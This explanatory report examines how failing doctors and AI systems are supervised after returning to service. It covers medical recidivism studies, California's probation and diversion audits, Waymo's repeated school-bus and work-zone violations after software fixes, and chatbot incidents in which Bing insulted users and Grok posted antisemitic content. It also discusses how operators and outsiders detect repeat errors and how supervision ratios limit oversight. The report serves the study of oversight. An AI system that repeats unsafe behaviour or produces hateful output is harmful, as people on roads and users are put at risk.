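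In 565 days, or about 400 working days, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and repeats an error in 2% of cases would make about 160 further errors if nobody intervened. The commission might intervene in the worst cases, because it can suspend a licence before a hearing. The average includes many cases of broken orders, which may take more or less time than clinical complaints.

Clinicians who went on to reoffend had received an average of 3.2 complaints before their first discipline, which came an average of 7.3 years after a complaint, presumably the first. In the five years after that discipline, 89% of the repeat offenders received a new complaint, and three-quarters of those complaints led to another action. Between the sixth and tenth years, 27 of the 66 received complaints, 55% of which led to discipline. A practice monitor who leaves after 12 to 18 months would be gone before any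 of these later complaints.

### How soon another complaint or claim follows

Larger studies have measured the time between one complaint or malpractice claim and the next. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 complaints that Australian patients made against 11,148 doctors between 2000 and 2011. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) covers 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 US doctors between 2005 and 2014.

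| Doctor's record | Chance of another within one year | Chance of another within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three complaints (Australia) | 38% | 57% |
| Five complaints (Australia) | 59% | 79% |
| Ten or more complaints (Australia) | 97% | Not given |
| Three paid claims (US) | Not given | 24% |

After a third complaint, half of the Australian doctors would have another within about a year and a half. Of those who had no further complaint in the first year, about 31% had one in the second. In both countries, the risk rose with each complaint or paid claim. An Australian doctor with five complaints had six times the risk of a doctor with one. American doctors with six or more paid claims had over 12 times the risk of those with one, according to Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016).

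The difference between 57% and 24% is weak evidence that Australian doctors are worse. An Australian patient can complain in writing for free, and the agencies that handle complaints generally don't rule on their merit. An American claim enters the figures only if it is paid, and The Hospitalist notes that some payments never reach the national data bank.

A single paid malpractice claim can also be a warning of more. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, found that 12.4% of US doctors with one paid claim in 2009–2013 had at least one more in the next five years, compared with 3.3% of doctors with none and 37% of doctors with three or more. Lawyers seeking out doctors who have already paid out are unlikely to explain the pattern, because it was the same in states that publish doctors' claims and states that don't.

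Bismark and colleagues also found that the risk of another complaint rose sharply in the first six months and then declined. This is weak evidence for watching a returning doctor most closely at the start, because the study used the dates on which patients filed complaints, not the dates of their treatment. A patient who complains in March may be describing an operation that took place before another patient complained in January, so some early complaints may not involve a repeat. Most of the doctors were also not returning from a restriction.

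Studdert (2017), in *Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints*, points out that a burst of complaints may have a different cause from a steady series. A burst might follow a crisis in the doctor's life, for example. He calls for research on the timing of complaints and says there is little evidence on what restores such doctors to safe practice.

### California's deadlines for staff

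California's medical board has unusually specific rules on how quickly its staff should respond when a doctor on probation breaks a condition. *Probation Unit*, a July 2016 presentation by Delp and Houston, sets out the steps for each kind of violation. The most serious cases go to the state's Attorney General, who can file a petition to revoke the doctor's probation. Staff can also issue a cease practice order, which requires the doctor to stop work.

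| Violation | Time limit for staff | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Practising while suspended, or prescribing forbidden drugs | 24–48 hours | Refer to investigators, then send to the Attorney General |
| Confirmed positive test for drugs or alcohol | 24–48 hours | Ask for an explanation, issue a cease practice order, send to the Attorney General |
| Failing a required clinical training programme | 24–48 hours | Issue a cease practice order, send to the Attorney General |
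| No approved practice monitor after 60 days | 24–48 hours | Issue a cease practice order |
| No monitor proposed after 30 days | 3–5 business days | File a non-compliance report and write to the doctor, who has 7 business days to comply |
| Drug log that conflicts with the state prescription database | 7 business days | Ask for an explanation, check with the pharmacy |

A referral to the Attorney General starts a legal case but doesn't by itself stop the doctor from working. When a doctor prescribes drugs against an order, the listed steps include a referral but no cease practice order. The rules are stricter for a doctor who fails a drug test, even though the forbidden prescribing has already involved a patient.

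The presentation lists no step for staff to take when a practice monitor reports that a doctor's care was substandard. The violations it lists involving monitors are administrative, such as failing to propose a monitor or to make sure that the monitor sends quarterly reports. Staff may have other procedures for a bad report, but the published time limits don't cover the repeat errors that monitoring is supposed to find. The doctor also proposes the monitor, and the board's staff then approve the choice.

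The time limits start only when staff learn of a violation. A monitor who finds a dangerous prescription the day after sending a quarterly report could wait three months to mention it without missing a reporting deadline. Even if staff then responded within 48 hours, most of the delay would already have passed. An AI company that promises to act on incidents within a day has the same problem if its staff read the logs once a month.

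At the time of the presentation, 605 doctors were on probation, 162 of them for gross negligence or incompetence and 85 for their own drug or alcohol misuse. In the 2015–16 financial year, the unit sent the Attorney General 36 cases that could end in revocation, up from 20 the year before. The increase could be due to more violations or stricter enforcement.

### Whether staff met their deadlines

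The best evidence on compliance comes from a different California programme, the Physician Diversion Program, which let doctors with addictions or mental illness receive treatment confidentially while the medical board monitored them. Participants usually agreed to random drug tests, group meetings and observation by a colleague at work. If a practising doctor tested positive for alcohol or a prohibited drug, policy required the programme to immediately stop the doctor from working.

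The California State Auditor's *Medical Board of California’s Physician Diversion Program* (2007) examined the files of a sample of participants. Between November 2005 and October 2006, these participants took 1,084 drug tests, of which 31 were positive. Twelve of the positive results came from doctors who were practising at the time. The programme removed the doctor from work immediately in three of these cases, took between two and 14 days to do so in five, and never did so in the other four.

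One doctor tested positive for alcohol, but the laboratory took a week to report the result. The doctor blamed barbecue sauce and kept working for another 14 days, until the programme stepped in after a second positive test for alcohol and one for a painkiller. The programme therefore acted 21 days after the first test. Results took more than a week to arrive for 10 of the 42 samples that were positive or suspiciously diluted.

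These are small numbers from a programme that no longer exists. But a positive drug test is much clearer evidence than a questionable chart, and the policy left staff little discretion. If staff acted immediately in only three of 12 cases, there is little reason to expect faster action when reviewers have to argue about whether a doctor's treatment was substandard.

The auditor also found gaps in the supply of information:

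- Therapists should have sent 51 reports on the sampled doctors, but the programme received 17.
- It received 59 of 78 reports from the colleagues who observed doctors at work. Two of these observers worked for the doctor they were supposed to monitor.
- In June and October 2006, 26% of drug tests did not take place on the randomly chosen date, most often because the doctor had asked for a holiday. Many of these requests never received proper approval.

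Missing reports can hide a problem for months. One doctor stopped attending therapy in October 2005, but the programme didn't find out until about April 2006. The doctor tested positive for alcohol that July and later for cocaine. The missing quarterly report should have prompted a phone call in December, though the auditor doesn't claim that stopping therapy caused the relapse.

Information also moved slowly between departments. The programme decided that one doctor had relapsed in May 2006 and again in July, but didn't tell the board's enforcement staff until December. In five cases, it relaxed a doctor's requirements even though reports were missing. It let one of these doctors increase their hours from 20 to 32 a week after three months without an approved observer.

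Deadlines seemed to help when managers tracked them. In 2005, the programme set a goal of testing new participants within seven days of their first contact and began reporting its results to the board. The average wait fell from 35 days in 2003–04 to 18 days in 2005–06. That still missed the goal, but the programme's administrator credited the improvement mainly to the goal and the reporting.

The board voted to close the programme in the summer of 2007. Auditors had been finding problems with it since the 1980s, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rehab program for doctors out*.

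Later reviews give some reason for concern about staffing. Alexan RPM's *Enforcement Monitor Final Report* (2023), an independent review of the board's enforcement work, found that a shortage of investigators had delayed investigations. Its stated scope did not include the probation unit's deadlines, so it doesn't show how often staff meet the 24–48 hour limit. In August 2025, the Medical Board of California (2025) reported four vacant probation monitor posts. The old diversion programme cut back its contact with some doctors when it was short of case managers, though the vacancies don't prove that probation staff are missing deadlines.

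### Errors that never reach the record

A repeat error appears in a licensing record only if someone notices it, reports it and provides enough evidence for the board to act. A low repeat rate can therefore mean that doctors are practising safely or that their repeat errors are not reaching the board. Suppose 30% of disciplined doctors in one state reoffend, and the board learns of a fifth of them. In another state, 7.5% reoffend, and the board learns of four-fifths of them. Both boards would report a repeat rate of 6%.

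Hyman and colleagues note that only a small percentage of medical errors lead to malpractice claims, but most paid claims probably involve negligence. A claim is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but having no claims is weak evidence of safety. The same is probably true of discipline. In CPEP's chart reviews, even the retrained doctors averaged nearly three failing charts each, and without the reviews a board might never have heard of those cases.

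Closer supervision can also make a group of doctors look worse. Boards check for themselves whether doctors have taken their courses and drug tests, but they usually depend on other people to report clinical errors. This may be one reason broken orders made up so much of Washington's repeat discipline.

Solo practitioners made up 53% of Washington's repeat offenders but only 7% of its clinicians. Since they have fewer colleagues to report them, their true share of repeat errors could be even higher. The study doesn't report how many of the clinicians disciplined only once worked alone, so solo practice may raise the risk of a first offence without making a second more likely.

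*Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* describes how PBI Education, a course provider, tried to measure recidivism among its own graduates. The provider searched public records for 297 California clinicians who had passed its courses on ethics, professional boundaries or professionalism between 2010 and 2014. For 87 of them, it found no document explaining why they had taken the course, so it couldn't recognise a repeat. It followed the other 210, mostly doctors and pharmacists, for six to 11 years.

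Six of them (2.9%) repeated their original offence, and another 14 (6.7%) committed a different one. With only six cases, the true rate for repeating the same offence could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. A further 28 had other dealings with their regulator. Some had surrendered their licence or retired, so they had less time to reoffend. PBI also left out anyone who failed the course, and counted only accusations that the regulator acted on.

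PBI lists 12 reasons why repeat offending is hard to measure, several of which would make the rate look too low. An employer may deal with a repeat offence internally without telling the board. A doctor may move to another state and reoffend there, and the new board may not know about the first offence. Orders use broad terms such as "unprofessional conduct", so researchers have to read the original accusation to tell whether a new offence matches the old one. Years can pass between an accusation and the board's final order, so a short study will miss many cases.

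Other problems would make the rate look too high. A study that counts every later board action as a repeat offence would include some licence surrenders unrelated to new misconduct. It would also include a clinician PBI found who had broken probation by missing a single drug test because the laboratory closed early.

Boards could learn more from complaints that didn't lead to discipline. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that they keep complete records of complaints, investigations and decisions not to act, so they can recognise a series of minor violations. Alexan RPM requested files on 37 California complaints about deaths and serious injuries that the board had closed without a field investigation, but documents were available for only 19. The board's complaint unit kept documents for one year if it found no problem. In Bismark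 and colleagues' data, 62% of doctors with a third complaint went at least a year without another, so under California's policy the documents from an earlier complaint could be gone before the next one arrived.

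## AI systems returned to service after failures

Recall reports and regulators' orders on self-driving cars often give dates that medical licensing records leave out, such as when an error first happened, when the company changed the software and when the next known error happened. The best-documented cases involve Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Waymo must report safety defects to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

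The table sets out three fixes that Waymo made after an index failure. Each time, the same kind of error happened again.

| | School buses | Freeway work zones, April fix | Freeway work zones, June fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index failure | Cars passed stopped school buses, September to November 2025 | Six entries into closed work zones in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April 2026 | Seven entries into work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May 2026 |
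| Fix | Software update, on every car by 17 November 2025 | Changes to how Waymo identifies and responds to closures | Software update, on every car by 29 June 2026, and more remote assistance |
| Conditions of return | None, because service never stopped | Limits on freeway driving until the changes were in place | No freeway driving until the update began; public rides from 29 July, in one city first |
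| First known repeat error | 1 December 2025 | 18 May 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Who caught it | A camera on the school bus | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Detection delay | Not disclosed | One day at most | Six days at most |
| Action delay | No restriction known by November 2026 | One day at most | Six days at most in California |

The public record gives the dates of the freeway errors and the restrictions that followed, but not when someone recognised the problem. Detection delay and action delay together came to one day in May and six days in November.

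### School buses in Austin

Waymo programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on before the driver had pulled in the stop arm.

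The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, but only later established that it was the first of a series. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first event.

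Waymo knew of 12 citations for driving around stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency's request for information describes the incident that concerned it, in which a car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a school bus, and turned left around the front of the bus.

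Nobody is known to have restricted the cars during those eight weeks. On 20 November, the Austin school district in Texas demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted five violations since 5 November, when Waymo wrote that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars didn't receive them until 17 November, and Austin had recorded its first 19 violations by 14 November.

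The next violation is harder to explain away, because every car had had the update for two weeks when a bus camera recorded it on 1 December. It brought the district's count to 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo announced a recall four days later, but said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall did not change the cars' software, because the remedy it described was the November update they already had.

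The district also offered to let Waymo test its cars around real buses. In early December, it provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. A test like this can expose a gross fault, but even 100 stops without an error would have left an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, and that limit would have applied only to stops in a parking lot.

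By mid-January, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations, 19 in about 13 weeks of school before the update and five in about five weeks after it, excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. At the old rate, there would have been about seven in those five weeks. Even if the rate hadn't changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these counts aren't enough to tell whether the update helped.

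The update may have fixed only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while Austin had recorded 19 violations. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Not every violation leads to a citation, which could explain some of the difference. But Hafezizadeh described some cars that didn't stop at all, whereas the recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped and then set off too soon. Engineers tend to define an index failure by its cause rather than by what the car did, which is how the people at risk define it. Supervisors who count only errors with the original cause will miss repeats that look the same to people on the street.

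### The remote assistant's wrong answer

One of the January violations had a human cause. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

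The car stopped correctly and sent the right question to its remote supervisor, whose mistake turned a safe stop into a violation. The supervisor did look at the case, so the problem was the supervisor's sensitivity, and more frequent checking would not have helped. This differs from the usual weakness of remote assistance, in which the software never requests help.

The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The agent may have had a poor view or too little time. Four vehicles had already driven past the bus before the agent answered, which may have made it seem that traffic could go. The number of cars an agent serves at once could also matter.

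A wrong "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed it by only a minute or so. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence for "no", for example by asking a second agent or keeping the car still until the bus moves off. Keeping the car still is safer, because the nursing trial of double checks suggests that a second person catches only some of the errors that the first one misses.

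Software engineers could not have prevented this error by correcting the fault they found in October. Anyone supervising the return would still count it as a repeat error, because a car again passed a stopped school bus. Like the others, it came to light through cameras on the bus that film passing vehicles. Two days later, the district reported another violation, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

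### The federal review of the school-bus fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (a review of whether a recall worked) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, puts this at nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. The query, opened 340 days after the violation of 1 December, imposes no restriction and makes no finding of fault.

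Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA filing RQ26006. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of which happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will now assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The public version of the filing does not show the total, so the majority could be six incidents out of 11 or 60 out of 110.

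Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true, since the later incidents could all have happened between November and March.

A majority of incidents after the fix does not by itself mean that the fix failed, because the period after it was longer. Judging roughly by Austin's calendar, schools were open for about 13 weeks between August and the fix and about 35 weeks between the fix and early November 2026. Even if the update had halved the weekly number of incidents, most would still have come after it.

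But if the incidents ended in March, the November update looks much less effective. There were only about 14 weeks of school between the update and mid-March, nearly the same number as before it. If most incidents fell in those 14 weeks, the weekly number can hardly have dropped. A growing fleet or better reporting could explain some of that. Otherwise, either something other than the update must have ended the problem in March, or incidents have continued without citations.

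The lack of citations is still useful evidence. Austin had about 20 weeks of school between mid-March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in that time puts an upper limit of about 0.15 a week on the underlying rate, compared with about one violation a week just after the fix. That would be a large improvement, provided that the district's cameras and ticketing worked as before and the cars still met as many buses. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the number of encounters, so the cars could also have avoided citations by taking different routes when children travel to school.

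### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's safety committee began reviewing the six events on 20 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until staff had improved how the service received information about closures and responded to them.

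Soon after these changes, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The committee restricted freeway driving the next day. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's account, also posted that day, of a car driving through cones, swerving around trucks and leaving the police behind. Waymo's report doesn't specify whether the committee learned of the problem from its own data, the police or passengers.

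The second fix took longer. Waymo's safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June, engineers began installing new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

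Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Public rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes a company statement that Waymo was returning to its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

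Nobody appears to have sat at the wheel. The recall report mentions software, operational changes and remote assistance, but no safety drivers, and the announcement of public rides included no promise of any. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, later described the freeway service as driverless. The recall report gives no details of who was on board between 25 June and 29 July, so Waymo may have put staff in some cars during those five weeks.

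#### The restriction of November 2026

On 5 November, 99 days after public rides resumed, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that workers could clear debris from a crash. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

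On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It said the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department noted that the cars had entered work zones again despite the restriction and corrections that followed the events of May.

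The public learned of the order only on 17 November, from a newspaper. Waymo then said that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance. It did not say when, so the combined delay outside California could have been as long as 12 days. The first known restriction in November came from the state, whereas in May Waymo had restricted freeway driving itself within a day.

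To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the conditions they are designed for. The published terms don't specify how many work zones the cars must handle without an error, or who must observe them. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported on 19 November that the ban would stay until Waymo supplied enough evidence. The DMV has given no timetable.

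Some human supervision has returned in the meantime. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), this testing can continue outside California. A safety driver can brake before the car reaches the cones, which a remote assistant may not have time to do. Waymo therefore seems to have used the closest form of supervision after the second failed fix, although it would have been most useful after the first.

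Waymo called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure holds on freeways, a ban could cause harm by moving passengers into more dangerous cars. But very little of the driving behind that average took place beside road workers, who never chose to share the risk. The DMV also did not restrict surface-street service, so many passengers can still take a Waymo by a slower route.

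#### What the fix covered

The June update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it did not apply to the traffic break on Interstate 280, where police were holding back traffic on an open freeway. A strict supervisor might therefore not count the event as a repeat error. But in both situations a car drove towards people working on a road that someone had closed to it, and the DMV's conditions cover both.

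The 99 days without a known incursion are also hard to interpret. Waymo had changed its operations to avoid planned work zones, and Engadget reports that it may reroute cars for reasons it knows in advance. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the cars encounter fewer work zones, so the record may show only that they had few chances to enter one. The remaining risk comes from closures that are new or mapped in the wrong place, which the cars must recognise for themselves.

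The 16 listed incursions happened on just four days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so when one car errs, every car nearby is at risk of doing the same. If Waymo had recognised the first incursion of each day at once and kept all other cars away from work zones until the next morning, it could have prevented up to 12 of the 16. The true figure is probably lower, because some cars may have entered within seconds of one another. For a fleet, action delay may need to be limited to minutes. Even the next-day response in May would have been too slow to prevent these clusters.

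### Flooded roads

Waymo restricted its cars fastest after an error in a flood. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes to apply the limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

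Later in May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio to address flooding, as reported in *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026). The pause may have been a precaution, without another error, but it suggests that the company no longer trusted the limits it had introduced a few weeks earlier.

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood and the day after the May work-zone errors, but it let them keep driving near school buses for the six weeks before the first cars received the correction. It did not need to understand the fault to restrict the cars. One possible reason for the difference is that the school-bus restriction would have interrupted more service. The hours that Austin asked for add up to more than eight per school day, including both rush hours, while floods are rare and local. Another possible reason is that the company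 compared how often its cars and human drivers illegally pass school buses. Its safety board looked at those rates before it decided on the recall.

A narrower restriction might have been less disruptive. Waymo could have kept cars off streets with bus stops when buses load, much as it kept them off flood-prone roads. It would have needed the district's routes and timetables, and would have had to check that the cars stayed away.

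### Uber and Cruise

Two companies had earlier put people back in their cars after a serious failure. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. After the crash, Uber stopped all its tests on public roads.

Uber returned nine months later in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car. The cars drove only in daylight and good weather, at no more than 25 mph. These rules were strict and easy to check, and the second employee gave some protection if the first stopped paying attention. But the rules also excluded the situation that had led to the death. The Tempe car had been travelling at about 40 mph in the dark, so a clean record on slow daytime trips would have been almost no evidence that the software could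 now handle that situation.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The agency said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. When a regulator relies on an operator for evidence, an incomplete account can cause much of the delay before the regulator acts.

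Cruise returned to the road in stages in spring 2024. Employees first drove the cars by hand in Phoenix, and then the software drove with a safety driver at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had restored driverless rides. Neither Uber nor Cruise is publicly known to have repeated its original failure, but after returning, both ran few cars and gave up the business within about two years. Their records show that a supervised return is practical, but not whether their fixes worked.

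### Chatbots

Chatbots have also returned with new limits. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot published long conversations in which it insulted them or said it loved them. In response, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later, it raised the limits to six and 60 and said it planned to raise them further.

Microsoft had noticed that its system went wrong in long conversations, so capping their length immediately removed most of the situations in which it was likely to fail. As with Uber's slow daytime trips, good behaviour under the cap could not show what would happen without it. But because Microsoft raised the cap in small steps, any repeat of the failures would probably appear while the limits were still tight.

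xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, promised closer monitoring after a failure, but this did not prevent a similar one. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. It promised to review future changes to the instructions and to set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

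Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update had left outdated instructions active for 16 hours. The causes differed slightly, but in both cases a change to the instructions led to racist material in public replies. Users shared the posts widely before xAI took the chatbot offline. Sixteen hours is far shorter than any delay in the medical records, but a chatbot can answer a huge number of people in that time.

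### Errors caught by operators and by outsiders

Waymo caught at least one of these errors, the school-bus event of 22 September 2025, before anyone else is known to have done so. But its staff identified the cause only in October, after more such events. Similarly, the first Phoenix work-zone error happened on 11 April, and the committee's review began nine days later, after five more cars had made the same mistake. An operator with complete recordings can still have a long detection delay if nobody treats the first event as the start of a pattern.

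People outside Waymo caught most of the school-bus violations. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch any driver who passed illegally, and it now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo cars made 24 of these, a tiny share, but nobody can compare their violation rate with that of other drivers without knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

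The cameras had an advantage over Waymo's own logs because they did not depend on the car recognising a bus. The district had no financial reason to overlook a violation, and the cameras already collected evidence for issuing tickets, so nobody had to set up a new monitoring scheme.

This kind of supervision is very uneven. A district without cameras would have depended on bus drivers or parents to report the same violations, and would probably have recorded far fewer. Work zones have no equivalent to these cameras, and the known errors there were discovered because workers, police or passengers were present, or because Waymo reported them. If a car enters an empty work zone at 3 a.m., the operator may be the only one who could find out.

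The public record contains most of the repeat errors that outsiders caught but an unknown fraction of those that operators caught. A violation recorded by a bus camera leads to a ticket and perhaps a news story, while a company that catches and corrects its own error the same afternoon may never tell anyone. These cases therefore don't show that outsiders are generally better at catching repeat errors.

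How quickly anyone acted depended more on who had authority than on who noticed the problem. The Austin district had the best evidence and made a clear request, but had no power to stop the cars. The DMV had that power and used it within six days. Waymo could act within hours, as it did in the flood, but it would lose fares if it stopped the cars.

### What the missing counts hide

All three Waymo fixes in the table were followed by a known repeat of the error. These fixes are not a random sample. They come from one company, and they received attention because the errors came back, whereas a fix that works leads to no second recall and no headlines. If the sample were random, the lower 95% limit on the share of fixes that fail would be 37%. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) mentions that Waymo also had to take cars off the road during a blackout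 in San Francisco because they could not handle the loss of traffic signals. If that problem has never recurred, it belongs in the sample as a success, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has.

Even when the date of a repeat error is known, the error rate is hard to estimate without the number of relevant encounters. If Waymo's cars passed 100 freeway work zones between the end of July and 5 November, three incursions would mean a failure rate of about 3%. If they passed 100,000, the rate would be 3 in 100,000, which may be better than that of careful human drivers. Fixes are hard to compare for the same reason. The June update was in public service for 99 days before a known repeat, and the April changes for less than four weeks, but the difference may only mean that the cars met fewer closures in the summer.

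After the May errors, Waymo changed its software, its handling of planned closures and the role of its remote assistants at the same time, while its fleet and service area kept growing. This makes it hard to tell which of these caused any later rise or fall in errors. A hospital has the same problem when it retrains a doctor, reduces the doctor's hours and adds a supervisor in the same month.

The cases also provide little evidence on harm, because none of the school-bus or work-zone errors described here caused a collision. Repeat errors without injuries are useful warnings, and regulators should act before someone is hurt. But we can't tell from these errors how often similar ones would eventually injure someone.

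Two separate records of the same errors could answer some of these questions. Suppose Austin's cameras recorded 20 violations over some period, Waymo's monitoring independently recorded 15, and 12 events appeared on both lists. Waymo would have caught 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all violations, the true total would be about 25. The two lists together contain 23, so both would have missed about two violations. The estimated total would be too low if the cameras and the company tended to miss the same difficult cases, such as a bus half hidden by a lorry. But the comparison would still give an estimate of how sensitive Waymo's monitoring is to real errors, without anyone deliberately introducing errors near school buses.

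## How many systems one person can supervise

The supervision ratio is the number of doctors, vehicles or AI agents that one person watches at once. It limits how much of their work the supervisor can check and affects how soon the supervisor can step in. The most detailed medical evidence on this ratio comes from operating rooms, where one doctor often oversees several operations at the same time.

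### Anaesthetists covering several operating rooms

In many US hospitals, a specialist nurse stays with each patient during an operation while a doctor, the anaesthetist, supervises two or more rooms. The anaesthetist should be in the room for the most demanding parts, such as putting the patient to sleep and waking them. This is impossible when two rooms reach a demanding part at the same time.

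In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to work out how often this would happen. They marked every minute when a room needed an anaesthetist, including emergencies such as a blood oxygen level below 90% for two minutes. They then checked, for each of 202 working days, whether a team of a given size could have covered every room that needed one.

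With one anaesthetist for every two rooms, the team would have been short of anaesthetists for at least five minutes on 35% of days. With one for every three rooms, it would have been short on 99%. Epstein and Dexter calculated these figures from a timetable and didn't observe lapses in care or measure harm to patients. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead objected that anaesthetists cover for one another and that a case sometimes waits until one is free. The calculation already allowed any anaesthetist to cover any room, so the stronger part of their objection is that some cases can wait. That applies when the patient is still awake, but not when the patient's oxygen is falling.

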